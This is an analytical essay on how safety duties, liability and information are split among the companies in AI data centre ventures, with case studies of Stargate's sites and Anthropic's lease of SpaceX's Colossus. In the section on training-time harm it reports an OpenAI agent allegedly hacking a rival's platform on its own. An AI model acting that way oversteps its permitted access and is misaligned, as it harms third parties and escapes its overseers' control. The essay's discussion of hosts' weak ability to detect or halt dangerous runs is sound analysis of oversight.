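# Who Is Responsible for Safety When Several Companies Build AI Computing Infrastructure Together

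## How control, liability and information are divided in a compute venture

The companies that train and run the most capable AI models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, and they rarely build, own and run them alone. An AI data centre is a building or campus of computers with specialised chips, plus their power supply and cooling. One company may own the land, another the buildings and a third the chips, while the company whose model runs there owns none of it. A compute venture is any arrangement in which two or more companies jointly finance, own, build, operate or use a large AI data centre, whether through a shared company or only through contracts.

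When several companies divide the work of a compute venture, they also divide the responsibility for safety. If one company owns and runs everything, it can prevent an accident, is the first to learn of the danger, and pays for the damage. In a compute venture, these roles may fall to three different companies, each with some reason to think that another is responsible. Oil, mining, nuclear, aerospace and drug companies have shared hazardous projects for decades, and courts and inquiries have had to work out which company was responsible for what, but they have so far decided very little about AI ventures.

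### The parties

Global Data Center Hub (2026) points out in *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* that a news story about a tech giant "building AI capacity" can describe quite different arrangements. The company may own the whole site, rent an empty building and fill it with its own machines, or rent computing that somebody else owns and runs.

These variants involve about eight kinds of party. A landowner sells or leases the land, a builder constructs the halls and the power plant, and financiers (banks, bond investors, private funds) supply the money. An owner holds title to the buildings or the machines. The host owns or runs the data centre where another company trains or serves its model. A chip supplier provides the processors. The developer trains the model and decides how to test and release it, and customers use it, often inside products that other firms have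 built. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) divides the infrastructure side more finely into those who use the equipment, those who host it, those who set it up and those who make its parts, and adds that one firm can be both user and host.

In practice, companies take on more than one role. Nvidia, a chip supplier, is also building a campus with the investment group SoftBank on a former nuclear site in Ohio, where OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, will take a 20-year lease, according to Law360's *2 Firms Guide Ohio Uranium Site Data Center Development*. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership with Fluidstack* describes a Texas venture between TeraWulf, a data centre owner, and Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, in which a third company, Google, backs $1.3 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations.

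Overlapping roles also affect who knows what. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, buys computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, invest in it and use its products. In October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company submits to the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that these suppliers may "gain insight" into how Anthropic's business runs and use it to compete with the company. A developer in that position has a commercial reason to show its host as little as possible, which means withholding information from the company that guards the building.

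In a hypothetical venture, an investment fund and a cloud company each own 40 percent of a project company, which is a company set up to hold a single project. An AI developer owns the remaining 20 percent. The project company has $1 billion in assets. The cloud company is the operator, which means it runs the site day to day, so it is also the developer's host. The fund is a non-operating partner, which provides money and votes but does not run the work. Thieves copy the developer's model from the site and use it to shut down hospitals and payment systems, and the victims lose $5 billion.

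### Three legal forms

The partners in the example chose a jointly owned project company because its creditors can normally claim only its own assets. Meta also chose joint ownership for Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana with development costs of about $27 billion. Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital would own 80 percent of the venture and Meta 20 percent. Meta manages the construction and the property, and it will lease every facility on the campus, at first for four years. It has also promised the venture a payment, up to a cap, if it gives up a lease and the campus is then worth too little. Data Center Frontier's *Meta's $27B Hyperion Campus* describes the attraction of keeping the project largely off Meta's balance sheet while Meta retains "execution control". The search for the responsible party should therefore start with Meta, even though it owns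 the smaller share.

Ownership of a venture can also change. The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Surges on $19B Anthropic AI Lease, $450M Fluidstack JV Exit* reports that TeraWulf later agreed to sell its 50.1 percent stake in the Texas venture, although the venture is based on a 25-year hosting commitment. A safety promise that depends on one partner's experience may not hold after that partner sells its stake.

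An unincorporated joint venture does not create a separate company. The partners each own a share of the assets directly and sign an agreement that appoints one of them as operator. Oil companies have long worked this way, and the best-known case of such a project going wrong is the Macondo well, which had an operator, two minority partners and their contractors. Because there is no separate company to take on the project's debts, the partners' agreement and the general law of joint ventures determine who owes what.

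Companies can build computing infrastructure through a chain of leases and service contracts, without a common owner. Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, began as a joint venture and became a chain of this kind. Anthropic relies on one too. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Forlini reports that under the newer part of Anthropic's programme, outside partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the centres, while Anthropic leases the computing. The chips can also have a separate owner. In one deal that Forkast describes, a special-purpose company buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, and the special-purpose company's lenders rely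 on the credit of the chip company Broadcom.

Contracts of this kind are detailed but may not cover what a safety regulator would ask about. WilmerHale's *Data Center Outsourcing* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises them to provide for unfinished buildings, future power, pending permits, construction schedules, specialised equipment and third-party infrastructure. Most of these provisions concern whether the capacity is delivered. A company in the chain has a duty to guard a model, or to halt a dangerous training run, only if a contract or the law imposes one.

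### Four kinds of safety

Fires, generator exhaust, noise and workplace accidents can harm the site, its workers and its neighbours. The builder, the owner and the host can do the most about these hazards, and a landowner can set conditions in the lease. A developer that rents computing remotely may never see the site.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. Their security depends on three companies. The host controls physical access, staff and the network. The developer decides who may open the files and how to encrypt them. A flaw in the supplier's hardware can defeat the protections of both. The theft in the example could therefore start with a weakness at any of the three.

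A model can also do harm before any customer uses it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites a newspaper report from July 2026 that an OpenAI agent, a model that takes actions on its own, had hacked a rival's platform by itself. During training and testing, the developer designs the experiments, reads the results and can stop the run. The host can switch the machines off, but it sees mostly how much power they draw and how much data leaves the building, so it will rarely know when it should.

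The developer, and any company that sells access to the model, can limit customer misuse by refusing accounts, watching for abuse and cutting people off. A lender or a landowner can do almost nothing about it. Responsibility may shift as the model passes from one company to another. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that when a company downstream strips out a model's safety guardrails, the developer should bear less liability and the deployer or user should bear more.

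Real incidents will cross these divisions. The theft in the example begins as a failure to protect the weights and ends as misuse by people who were never customers of any of the companies.

### When one company answers for another

American courts decide whether companies have formed a joint venture by looking at what they do together, whatever their paperwork calls the arrangement. Under the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 3712. Joint Ventures* (2025), a joint venture exists if the parties combine property, skill or knowledge in a single business, each owns part of that business, they control it jointly (even if they delegate the control), and they agree to share profits and losses. Each member is liable for wrongs that another commits in furtherance of the venture. The agreement need not be written, since a jury can infer it from the parties' conduct.

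Under the California authorities, a company that puts in capital without a right to take part in management is not a joint venturer. Some courts have required more than a right to take part. The court in *Huff v. Rosenberg* relied on the Restatement of Torts, a widely cited summary of American case law, which requires "an equal right to a voice" in the direction of the enterprise. In *Stock v. Fife* (1982), the Massachusetts Appeals Court called the doctrine "narrowly defined and narrowly applied". Both cases involved car passengers, so they are weak guides to a data centre, but a 20 percent partner whom the others can always outvote would certainly cite them to argue that it is not a joint venturer.

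The fund, the cloud company and the developer would probably all count as joint venturers in California if they had not formed a project company. Because the project company has limited liability, they are not normally liable for its debts merely because they own it. Each partner is still liable for its own carelessness, and a court may hold the owners liable for the company's debts if they have abused the company.

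When liability is tied to control, an investor with good legal advice may avoid looking closely at the venture. A fund that insists on a veto over unsafe training runs becomes more useful as a check, but also easier to sue. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) records the same worry about software, that operators might escape liability for AI programs by failing to control them.

Companies in a chain of leases usually have no joint control. The Kansas courts, in *Cullip v Domann*, state the general rule that no one has a duty to control another person's conduct without a special relationship, such as that of parent and child. A lender that hears of a developer cutting corners would probably have no duty to step in. Under the same decision, an outsider may use the joint enterprise rule to sue one member for another's wrong, but the members may not use it against each other.

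Hiring a contractor transfers the work and much of the liability. A company is not usually liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but West Virginia courts (2023) apply a rule from the Restatement that requires the hirer to take reasonable care to choose a competent contractor. The rule covers work that is dangerous unless done well and any duty the hirer owes to outsiders. If the cloud company picked the cheapest guards it could find, that choice could make it liable for the physical harm that followed. Victims with purely financial losses would need to rely on another rule. Some duties, often statutory ones, are non-delegable, meaning they stay with the hirer however carefully it chose the contractor.

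### What the victims recover

Suppose a court finds the project company liable for the whole $5 billion. If only the company is liable, the victims share its $1 billion in assets and the other $4 billion goes unpaid. They may get less, because lenders with a claim on the buildings are paid first. If the company had borrowed $700 million against its assets, about $300 million would remain for the victims.

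Now suppose the partners are also liable, because of a statute, a guarantee or their own fault, for the $4 billion that the company cannot pay. Under several liability, each partner owes only its own share: $1.6 billion for the fund, $1.6 billion for the cloud company and $0.8 billion for the developer. If the developer is insolvent, the victims cannot recover its $0.8 billion. Under joint and several liability, the victims can recover the whole loss from any responsible party, so the solvent partners have to cover the developer's share.

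| Amounts in $ billion; the developer is insolvent | Company | Fund | Cloud company | Developer | Victims recover | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability stops at the company | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Several liability | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Joint and several liability | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The two solvent partners each bear $2 billion once they have settled with each other. The victims could collect the full $4 billion from the fund alone, leaving the fund to seek $2 billion from the cloud company.

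These rules also affect spending on safety before an accident. Suppose the theft has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The expected harm is then $50 million a year, but partners behind a project company can lose at most its $1 billion, so their own expected loss is $10 million a year. They therefore have no financial reason to buy a safeguard that costs $20 million a year and removes the risk, even though it would prevent $50 million in expected harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

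Each company's share of responsibility is also hard to prove. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* finds this difficulty in a chain where different companies supply the data, train the model, adapt it and deploy it. Joint and several liability leaves most of the difficulty to the defendants, who must divide the damages among themselves, while several liability can leave it to the victims. The paper points to the American Superfund law on polluted sites, which puts the burden of proof on the polluters.

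Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless with the weights, so they are more likely to recover the sums in the table. The sums themselves do not change, and victims still have to prove who caused the harm.

An indemnity is a promise by one party to bear losses that another would otherwise have to pay. It moves money between companies but doesn't change the victims' rights. If the developer had indemnified its partners against any harm from its model, the victims would still collect their $5 billion under joint and several liability, and the fund and the cloud company would then each have a $2 billion claim against an insolvent developer. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that Anthropic's filing discloses uncapped indemnities. Such a promise is worth only what the company making it can pay.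 The financial guarantees in these deals don't protect the public, since Google's backstop in Texas covers lease payments and Meta's covers the value of a campus.

### Three ways to lose a duty

Sometimes nobody holds the duty. Ethicists call this the problem of "many hands", which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes as a bad outcome for which no individual is clearly responsible because so many took part. *Governing AI Agents* cites work by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues suggesting that companies in AI supply chains may create this problem strategically. In the example, the cloud company's contract might cover power and cooling, the developer's might cover rent, and neither might mention who checks the network for stolen files. Each company could then show that it had kept its promises. Policy discussion can also overlook some of the parties involved. The *International AI Safety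 Report 2026* expresses doubt that existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. That list omits the owners and hosts of data centres.

A duty can also fall on a company that lacks the power or information to perform it. Regulation generally assumes that whoever must control a risk also knows about it, but Reed and colleagues argue that this assumption fails in AI supply chains because no single company sees the whole chain. They give three reasons why the firm responsible for a risk may not see it: a supplier keeps the knowledge confidential, the supplier does not know that it has created the risk, or the risk appears only when separate parts work together. They write about firms that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, but the same reasons also apply to data centres. If a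 law required the cloud company to report dangerous behaviour by the model, it would be clear who had the duty, but that company would see only encrypted traffic and electricity use.

The partner that holds the duty may also be unable to pay. In the example, the developer knew the model best but has no money. Large companies face the same problem with the largest losses. Anthropic concedes in its filing that one insurer, or the insurance industry as a whole, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Fixing one of these problems can create another. Moving the duty from the developer to the fund would provide money for the victims, but it would also make the partner that knows least about the model responsible for preventing the theft.

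## Stargate: a joint venture that became a set of leases and contracts

On January 21, 2025, OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced a new company, Stargate, to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. They planned for it to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists four initial equity funders: SoftBank, OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was to have "financial responsibility" and OpenAI "operational responsibility", and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, was to be chairman.

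The announcement did not assign responsibility for safety to any company. OpenAI's operational role could be read to include it, since the company that runs a site usually answers for accidents there. But the announcement also said that Oracle, Nvidia and OpenAI would all "build and operate" the computing system, and S&P Global (2025) reported later that month that Oracle would operate the site in Abilene, Texas. After an accident, OpenAI and Oracle could each have named the other as the operator. A board could have settled the question, but the announcement named only its chairman and listed no decisions that required its approval.

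### How the joint company faded

The partners soon described Stargate differently. In September 2025, SoftBank announced five more sites with OpenAI and Oracle and called Stargate "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform" (SoftBank, 2025). A platform in this sense cannot own a building, employ a safety officer or be sued. The partners also counted projects with CoreWeave, a cloud company that was not an original funder, towards Stargate's planned capacity.

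Journalists reported in February 2026 that the joint company had no staff and was building nothing, after the partners disagreed over ownership and control. The journalists' sources were anonymous, so the details of the dispute deserve some caution. The partners' known investments fit the reports. In January 2026 OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million directly in SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary that builds power plants and data centres. OpenAI (2026) presented the deal "as part of Stargate", but a working joint company would have been the obvious way to make the investment. OpenAI has since described Stargate as an umbrella for its computing strategy.

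Anyone looking for the responsible company therefore has to look site by site.

### Abilene: five layers of companies

Abilene is Stargate's flagship site. Lancium, a Texas energy company, controls the land. Crusoe, a data centre developer, builds the campus, and announced in 2024 that it would own the buildings through a joint venture with the investors Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Banks have lent much of the construction money. Oracle leases the buildings, fills them with Nvidia's chips and sells the computing to OpenAI, which trains and runs its models there. The joint venture that owns the buildings includes none of the four companies that were going to fund Stargate.

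| Abilene | Who can act | Who would know | Who would probably pay | Missing from the public documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site and workers | Crusoe and its contractors; Oracle inside the halls | Crusoe, then Oracle | The careless employer or owner, and its insurers | How the lease divides upkeep and emergencies |
| Model weights | Oracle (building, machines, network); OpenAI (access, encryption) | Oracle for a break-in; OpenAI for a stolen password | Whichever was careless, if victims can prove it | The security standard, and any duty to report an intrusion |
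| Training and testing | OpenAI; Oracle by cutting off computing | OpenAI | OpenAI | Whether Oracle may, or must, stop a dangerous run |
| Customer misuse | OpenAI and firms that resell its models | OpenAI and those firms | The misuser, or OpenAI if it was careless | Whether OpenAI has to tell Oracle anything |

Construction workers have the clearest protection in this chain, because the federal workplace regulator does not have to pick a single responsible company. Under its policy for sites with several employers, it can cite the employer that created a hazard, the one whose staff were exposed to it, the one that should have corrected it, and the one with general control of the site. So two companies can be at fault for the same unguarded trench. If Crusoe's lenders had asked for a safety manager, that would not have released Crusoe from its own responsibility.

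The companies have published no comparable arrangement for the weights, and only the private contract between Oracle and OpenAI could show who checks that their protections work together. If Oracle's staff noticed large files leaving the building at night, they might mistake them for an ordinary backup. OpenAI would know that it had scheduled no backup but might not see the traffic, so someone must be responsible for comparing what the two companies know.

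### Ohio: one landlord and one tenant, on paper

The plan for the second site, the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio, is simpler but comes with far more paperwork. OpenAI (2026) announced on August 17, 2026 that SB Energy would "build, own, and operate" the data centre under a 20-year lease to OpenAI. The data centre will have about 8 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, some of it for training OpenAI's most advanced models. Construction should run until 2032, with the first 800 megawatts due in 2028.

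Even here, "operate" has two meanings. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes OpenAI as the company that will "build and operate" an "AI factory" on the site. Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of SB Energy's November filing, states that SB Energy supplies everything up to the racks and customers bring the servers and chips. SB Energy therefore probably operates the building, and OpenAI the computers. This sensible division would put the model weights on machines OpenAI controls, though SB Energy would still decide who can enter the building.

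SB Energy has little experience of that work. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy’s IPO filing* (2026), the company began in 2019 as a renewables developer, and in June 2026 its operating assets were solar power and batteries, with no data centres. It had bought a firm that builds and operates data centres only in 2025. This inexperience matters more for the security of a frontier model than for keeping the building weatherproof.

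Sources describe the data centre's land differently. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) placed it on leased land at the department's Portsmouth site, where the government once enriched uranium. SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, a request for federal help with permits, places the complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to that site. OpenAI's later announcement describes both private land and cleaned-up land that the department controls. If builders find leftover contamination, who pays may depend on whether it is on private or federal land.

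Responsibility for the power plant is harder to assign. SB Energy's permit notice describes the data centre buildings and gas-fired power plants as one project, with SB Energy as the sponsor. But by September, according to Latitude Media, SB Energy was telling investors in the prospectus for its planned stock market flotation that it does not expect to own or operate the gas plants. A separate SoftBank affiliate is developing them, and the prospectus describes the permits as "the responsibility of the developer and owner of such facilities". The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* reports that the US government owns the planned 9.2-gigawatt plant and Japan finances it. A neighbour worried about exhaust fumes would therefore have at least three organisations to contact.

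| Ohio | Who can act | Who would know | Who would probably pay | Missing from the public documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site and workers | SB Energy; the gas plant's developer and owner; the Energy Department on its land | SB Energy and its contractors | The careless employer or owner, and its insurers | The federal land lease; who will run the gas plant |
| Model weights | OpenAI on the machines; SB Energy at the doors; Nvidia for hardware flaws | OpenAI first, unless the break-in is physical | Whichever was careless, if victims can prove it | The security terms of OpenAI's lease |
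| Training and testing | OpenAI; SB Energy by cutting power | OpenAI | OpenAI | Any right or duty to cut power for safety |
| Customer misuse | OpenAI and firms that resell its models | OpenAI and those firms | The misuser, or OpenAI if it was careless | Whether the lease restricts how OpenAI uses the site |

OpenAI has promised the county a yearly report on local hiring, community investment, water use and energy use, and it says SB Energy will pay for the grid upgrades. The report's listed topics do not include injuries or security incidents, although OpenAI expects the site to create 35,000 construction jobs. OpenAI and Nvidia also plan a joint technical paper on keeping the site's computers running without interruption.

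SB Energy might hesitate to switch off a dangerous training run even if the lease allowed it, because OpenAI is its tenant, its shareholder and the source of most of its future business. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* reports that OpenAI signed 17 leases in August, had already invested $500 million in SB Energy, and holds warrants, which are rights to acquire more shares. SB Energy warns in its prospectus that it is "substantially dependent on OpenAI", according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026). To stop a run, SB Energy would have to shut down the customer that justifies its borrowing, relying on the judgment of engineers who can see only the electricity meter.

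### What Nvidia's $105 billion covers

Nvidia is guaranteeing up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts of the Ohio campus. Earlier reports had put the figure near $250 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026). Nvidia has an option to extend its support to the rest of the campus, but if it declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE.

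The guarantee is the best-documented contract at either site, because Nvidia (2026) filed a model version with the US securities regulator, with the tenant's name and many of the terms blacked out. It protects the landlord against a drop in the value of finished buildings. It is triggered if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay what it owes under the lease, provided the landlord also has the right to end the lease and intends to do so. Nvidia can then choose to take over the lease, name another company to do so, have the landlord look for a new tenant or a buyer, let the lease end, or put off the decision for up to a year while covering certain costs.

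A safety failure does not by itself trigger Nvidia's guarantee. If thieves copied OpenAI's weights from the site and used them to attack hospitals, Nvidia would owe nothing under the guarantee as long as OpenAI stayed solvent and kept paying rent. If lawsuits over the attacks bankrupted OpenAI, Nvidia might have to pay the landlord, but none of that money would go to the hospitals.

Nvidia would then have a claim against OpenAI alongside the hospitals, because OpenAI has agreed to reimburse it for whatever it pays out, according to The Next Web. Suppose OpenAI had $20 billion left, the victims had claims of $5 billion, Nvidia had paid out $35 billion, and all the claims ranked equally. Each creditor would get half of what it was owed, so the victims would recover $2.5 billion. The guarantee may not have made them worse off, since without it the landlord could have claimed much of the same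 money from OpenAI.

The contract gives Nvidia information and influence that could be used for safety. The landlord must promptly tell Nvidia about any default by the tenant under the project's contracts. It cannot end the lease over a default until Nvidia has had notice and a chance to fix the problem, though Nvidia has no duty to do so. If the lease required OpenAI to meet a security standard, Nvidia would learn of any breach the landlord noticed and could help fix it. The lease is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes such a standard.

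The same terms could also make it harder to add safety duties, because Nvidia generally has to consent in writing to changes to the lease. OpenAI and SB Energy could not simply add a duty after a near miss. If Nvidia did not approve the change and later took over the lease, it would not have to comply with it. The site's next tenant might also be a company nobody has considered yet. Nvidia says it could resell the capacity to "another qualified tenant", but the published contract gives only the financial requirements for qualifying, and Nvidia redacted the procedure for finding a replacement.

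Nvidia is also investing in the landlord, SB Energy, but it is unclear how much it will invest and whether it holds any shares yet. In August Nvidia (2026) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy "now". A later description from the prospectus, which Renaissance Capital reproduces, lists Nvidia as "expected to become" a holder of a particular class of shares through the flotation. Quartr's summary lists a prepaid purchase of $1.5 billion and a further $1.5 billion alongside the flotation, or $3 billion in all. Most likely, Nvidia has paid, or will pay, for shares it does not yet hold. The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* cites unnamed people who say the flotation could slip into next year. Until the flotation, Nvidia's influence over the site comes mainly from the guarantee and from its position as the exclusive chip supplier.

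### Abu Dhabi: governments join the chain

Stargate UAE, announced in May 2025, is a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology company with close ties to the ruling family, is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Exporting Nvidia's most advanced chips there requires a US licence. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved a first large batch for G42, on condition that the company met security and reporting requirements.

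Under these conditions, a public authority sets a security duty, a named company has to meet it, and the authority can withhold the next shipment if the company does not. The American leases may not include anything similar, as far as outsiders can tell. But the duty is narrow. Export controls exist mainly to keep chips and computing away from rival states, so they deal with who enters the building and who uses the machines, and much less with whether OpenAI tests a model properly before training it further. The United Arab Emirates also has its own authority over the land, the power supply and everyone working there. If the US government ordered a shutdown and the UAE government wanted the site to stay on, G42 would have to answer to both, and any staff its American partners had in the building would be under UAE authority.

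### Did the contracts make responsibility clearer?

There is a good case that the leases and contracts made responsibility clearer. The 2025 announcement used two vague phrases and could be read as naming up to three operators. In Ohio, one company owns the building, another rents it, and a third has promised to pay up to a fixed amount under stated conditions. A worker who falls from a roof there can find the owner's name in a permit file. If the originally planned company had gone ahead, its limited liability would also have made it harder for that worker to hold the partners liable.

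The case is weaker for matters further from the building. Abilene also runs on contracts, and its chain of contracts is longer than the one the partners announced. In Ohio, the landlord in Nvidia's contract is a limited liability company whose name is left blank in the published version, and the 17 leases may involve several such companies. A victim might still have to establish which company held the building and what it owned besides a mortgaged data hall. The public record on weights and training is no better in Ohio than at Abilene. The published contracts make clear who owes rent but not who is responsible for safety, which the unpublished pages may or may not address.

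The opposite complaint, that Stargate lost the only body in which all its partners would have sat, is wrong about the original plan. Nvidia was a technology partner without a share in the company, and the announcement did not mention Crusoe, Lancium or SB Energy. A joint board could have demanded incident reports from every site and stopped work at one after a failure at another, but the partners did not publish any safety task for it. Their lawyers might have resisted giving it one, because courts tie liability closely to control.

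I put more weight on what such a board could have become. Four shareholders meeting regularly could have voted, perhaps after a scare, to adopt one security standard for every Stargate site. OpenAI now has to negotiate that standard separately with each landlord and cloud supplier, and in Ohio it would probably need Nvidia's signature as well.

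## Anthropic in SpaceX's data centres: permits, security and the power to withdraw compute

Anthropic rents data centres from a company that trains rival models, unlike OpenAI, whose landlords in Texas and Ohio do not. The rocket company SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, gaining the Grok models and two very large data centres in the Memphis area, Colossus and Colossus II. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus and part of Colossus II to Anthropic, which now runs its Claude models there.

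This chain is much shorter than Stargate's. SpaceX owns and runs both the data centres and the chips, and hosts Anthropic, the developer. This mostly makes responsibility for the building easier to trace, but SpaceX's corporate group also stands to gain commercially if Anthropic runs into difficulties.

### The agreements

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus it filed in June 2026 before selling shares to the public, gives the original terms. Anthropic can use about 325,000 Nvidia chips and pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. After the first three months, either side may end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data. SpaceX adds that the arrangement lets it move the capacity to its own projects if it needs to, and that it is training Grok-5 at Colossus II. Bloomberg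 Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total payments at nearly $45 billion.

The two companies have since made the deal much bigger. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter, quotes the newer terms from Anthropic's October prospectus. Anthropic would pay up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, and about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Either company can still leave with 90 days' notice, but neither can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Anthropic could therefore lose the first block of capacity in early April 2027 and the second at the end of May.

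Anthropic initially wanted the machines mainly to serve Claude to subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. If that is still true, a shutdown at Colossus would disrupt service to customers more than training.

### Musk's right to reclaim the compute

When the companies announced the deal, Musk wrote on X that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff and been impressed. He added that SpaceX could take back the computing if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The software developer Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, reproduces the posts and presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, notes that this condition was missing from the press release and may also be missing from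 the contract.

The terms in the two prospectuses give SpaceX a different power.

| | The exit right in the filings | The right Musk described |
|---|---|---|
| Reason needed | None | Anthropic's AI harms humanity |
| Who may use it | Either company | SpaceX |
| Who judges the reason | No judgment needed | Musk did not say |
| Notice | 90 days, starting in January or March 2027 at the earliest | Musk did not say |
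| Where it appears | Both companies' prospectuses | A post on X |

From March 2027 SpaceX will hardly need the second right, because it can give notice on both agreements without a reason. The second right would matter before then, or in an emergency, because 90 days is too long to wait if a model is already doing serious damage. Many cloud contracts let the host suspend a customer immediately for illegal use or for endangering the host's network. These agreements may contain such a clause, and Musk may have been loosely paraphrasing it.

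SpaceX has not published the contracts. American securities rules require a company to file any contract on which its business substantially depends, and in May the regulator asked SpaceX what consideration it had given to filing these. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX answered that it did not depend on them because it could easily find other users for the machines and either party could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences". The exit right therefore helped keep the rest of the contract private. Outsiders do not know whether Anthropic could contest a finding of harm, whether it would get any money back, or whether SpaceX would have to wait while Anthropic moved its customers elsewhere.

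Musk has also given reasons unrelated to harm for wanting the compute back. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes him calling the deal a 180-day lease, which SpaceX kept short because it "might need the compute back". Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal* reports that SpaceX could do so if capacity gets "super tight". The prospectus is consistent with these statements. On the public evidence, SpaceX negotiated the exit right for commercial reasons.

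The power to withdraw compute could still work as a safety check. A host is one of the few outsiders that can physically stop a developer, and a developer with anxious investors and a product to launch may be slow to stop itself. SpaceX is also in a better position to act than SB Energy, which depends on OpenAI for most of its future business. Willison notes that Google has bought capacity from SpaceX too, so Anthropic is not its only tenant. But SpaceX would still lose a lot of revenue. Cape Fear Advisors reports that one customer, whom Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If SpaceX needed two months to find new customers for the machines, it would give up about $6.2 billion at the full rate, so it probably wouldn't withdraw compute on a whim.

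SpaceX, like other hosts, would see too little of what the model does to know when to act. In most cases Musk would learn of the harm from the news. Withdrawing the chips would also not shut Claude down, because it also runs on machines that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic would have less capacity and would have to decide which customers to drop, so a hospital that uses Claude to summarise patient notes might lose access while the harmful user kept it.

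SpaceX's motives are also mixed. When Claude runs short of computing power, some of its customers will try Grok, and SpaceX can use the chips it takes back to train the next Grok. Musk called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal. Gene Munster, an investor Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80 percent chance of surviving two years and attributed the remaining risk more to Musk's habit of changing his mind than to the contract's wording.

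SpaceX could also benefit from its power to withdraw compute without ever using it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) compares the dates in Anthropic's contracts and finds that SpaceX can give notice before the capacity meant to replace Colossus arrives. If SpaceX hinted in February 2027 that it might need the machines elsewhere, it would gain a lot of leverage in a negotiation over price.

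SpaceX could use its discretion to withdraw compute to stop a dangerous customer or to harm a competitor. At the moment it is better suited to harming a competitor, because SpaceX needs evidence to identify a real danger but can cut off a harmless customer without any. The contract could allow an emergency suspension only after an independent evaluator had confirmed the danger, and bar SpaceX from using the recovered chips for Grok for, say, six months. SpaceX could then still stop a dangerous customer, but it would have much less to gain from stopping a harmless one.

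Anthropic also has the exit right, so it can threaten to leave if it dislikes how SpaceX runs the site. As a tenant paying $3.1 billion a month, it has influence that few others have over the turbines that power Colossus II.

### The gas turbines in Southaven

The NAACP, the civil rights organisation, has sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech over 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. It alleges that the companies installed and ran the turbines for Colossus II without the permits required by the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives the alleged yearly emissions as more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

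Permits matter here because they let a regulator require pollution controls before a turbine starts, whereas a court reviewing it afterwards can act only once people have breathed the polluted air. The first Colossus site had a similar history. Willison writes that its turbines initially ran without Clean Air Act permits or pollution controls because the company classed them as "temporary", and that credible reports link the site to more hospital admissions.

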